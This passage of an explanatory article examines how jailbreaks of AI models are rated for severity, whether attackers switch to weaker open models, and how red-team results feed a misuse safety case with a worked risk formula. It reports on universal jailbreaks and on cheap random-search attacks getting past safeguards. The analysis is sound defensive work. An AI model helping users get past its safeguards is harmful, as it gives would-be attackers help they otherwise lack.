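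| Sum | 7 | 10 | |

The two jailbreaks' sums are fairly close, but the first has a capability gain of 0, meaning it gives an attacker nothing new. That keeps its rating at the bottom of the scale, and the developer can deal with it through ordinary policies. The second is urgent because a novice could use it to find flaws that they would otherwise need the unguarded model to find.

Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July. Scoring on it stops if a jailbreak's capability gain is 0. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, but the same jailbreak would now get a 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

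By the same logic, a jailbreak's rating falls when another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. That is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but a jailbreak rated low for this reason can still give harmful help. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival method, instead scores jailbreaks on how many companies and models they work on, how many subjects they cover and how good the answers are. A jailbreak that works on many models could score highly even if it gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

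### Whether attackers move to weaker models

FAR.AI argues that someone blocked by one model will probably try others, so overall security depends heavily on the least protected capable model they can access. The main reply is that the strongest models can do the most harm, so guarding them still keeps some capabilities from attackers. For example, Anthropic considers the model behind Fable 5 the best at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and an attacker who switched to a less capable model would lose that advantage.

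Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a harmful project without AI, 10% with the strongest model without safeguards, and 7% with a weaker model that anyone can jailbreak. Perfect safeguards on the strongest model would lower the chance from 10% to 7%, removing three of the eight percentage points that AI had added. If the chance with the weaker model were only 3%, the same safeguards would remove seven of the eight.

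The capability gap between guarded and unguarded models therefore matters a great deal, and it can be small. In July 2026, F5 Labs scored GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model with weak safeguards, within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that closed models generally lead open ones by four to eight months, though the lead may be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill.

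The institute argues that safeguards delay attackers' easy access to a new ability, which gives defenders time to use it to repair software or prepare in other ways. This argument is convincing if defenders use the time well. It doesn't justify weak safeguards on models just behind the frontier, because those models largely determine how long the delay lasts.

### From test results to a safety case

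To decide whether a guarded model is safe enough to release, developers can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes cases based on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from those based on safeguards. Once a model has those abilities, developers can make only the second kind of case.

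Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a hypothetical example. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and paid testers try to get answers from the guarded model. The developer records how long the testers need to get each number of answers, and adds time for account bans, which a separate team measures. It then estimates the yearly harm:

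risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. Safeguards change p(t) by making the same progress take longer:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker who needs r answers and makes Q requests a day would take r/Q days to get them from an unguarded model. E(r) is the extra time the safeguards add.

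Suppose ten novices a year attempt a project that needs 120 answers. Each makes two requests a day, and each one who finishes has a 1% chance of success. Without safeguards, the project takes 60 days. If five of the ten would persist that long, the expected number of successes is 0.05 a year. If the safeguards add another 60 days and only one novice would persist for 120 days, the expected number falls to 0.01 a year.

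A universal jailbreak changes this result because the attacker has to find it only once. If finding one took a novice a week, a 60-day project would take 67 days, and nearly everyone willing to work for 60 days would probably continue. The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours of expert time could therefore make little difference to the risk from a months-long project, unless novices need far longer than a week or the developer finds and fixes the jailbreak.

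FAR.AI's results are mainly useful for refuting a safety case. A developer can't credibly claim that getting past its safeguards is expensive if random search does it for $58. But finding no jailbreak for $14,200 is weaker evidence in favor of a safety case, since Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with up to $30,000.

The developer also has to subtract the risk that would exist without its model. If rivals already offer similar help, that risk is higher and the model adds less to it. Several companies could each show that their own model adds little while the total risk remains high, so a regulator would need to consider the total as well as each company's contribution.

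Clymer and colleagues propose that developers keep testing after release and correct a deployment within a month if the estimated risk is heading above an agreed limit. In their example simulation, the risk took three months to cross that limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. The simulation's inputs are mostly expert guesses, and the researchers call the calculation a toy model. They leave open how to make a similar argument for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which probably include some cyberattacks.
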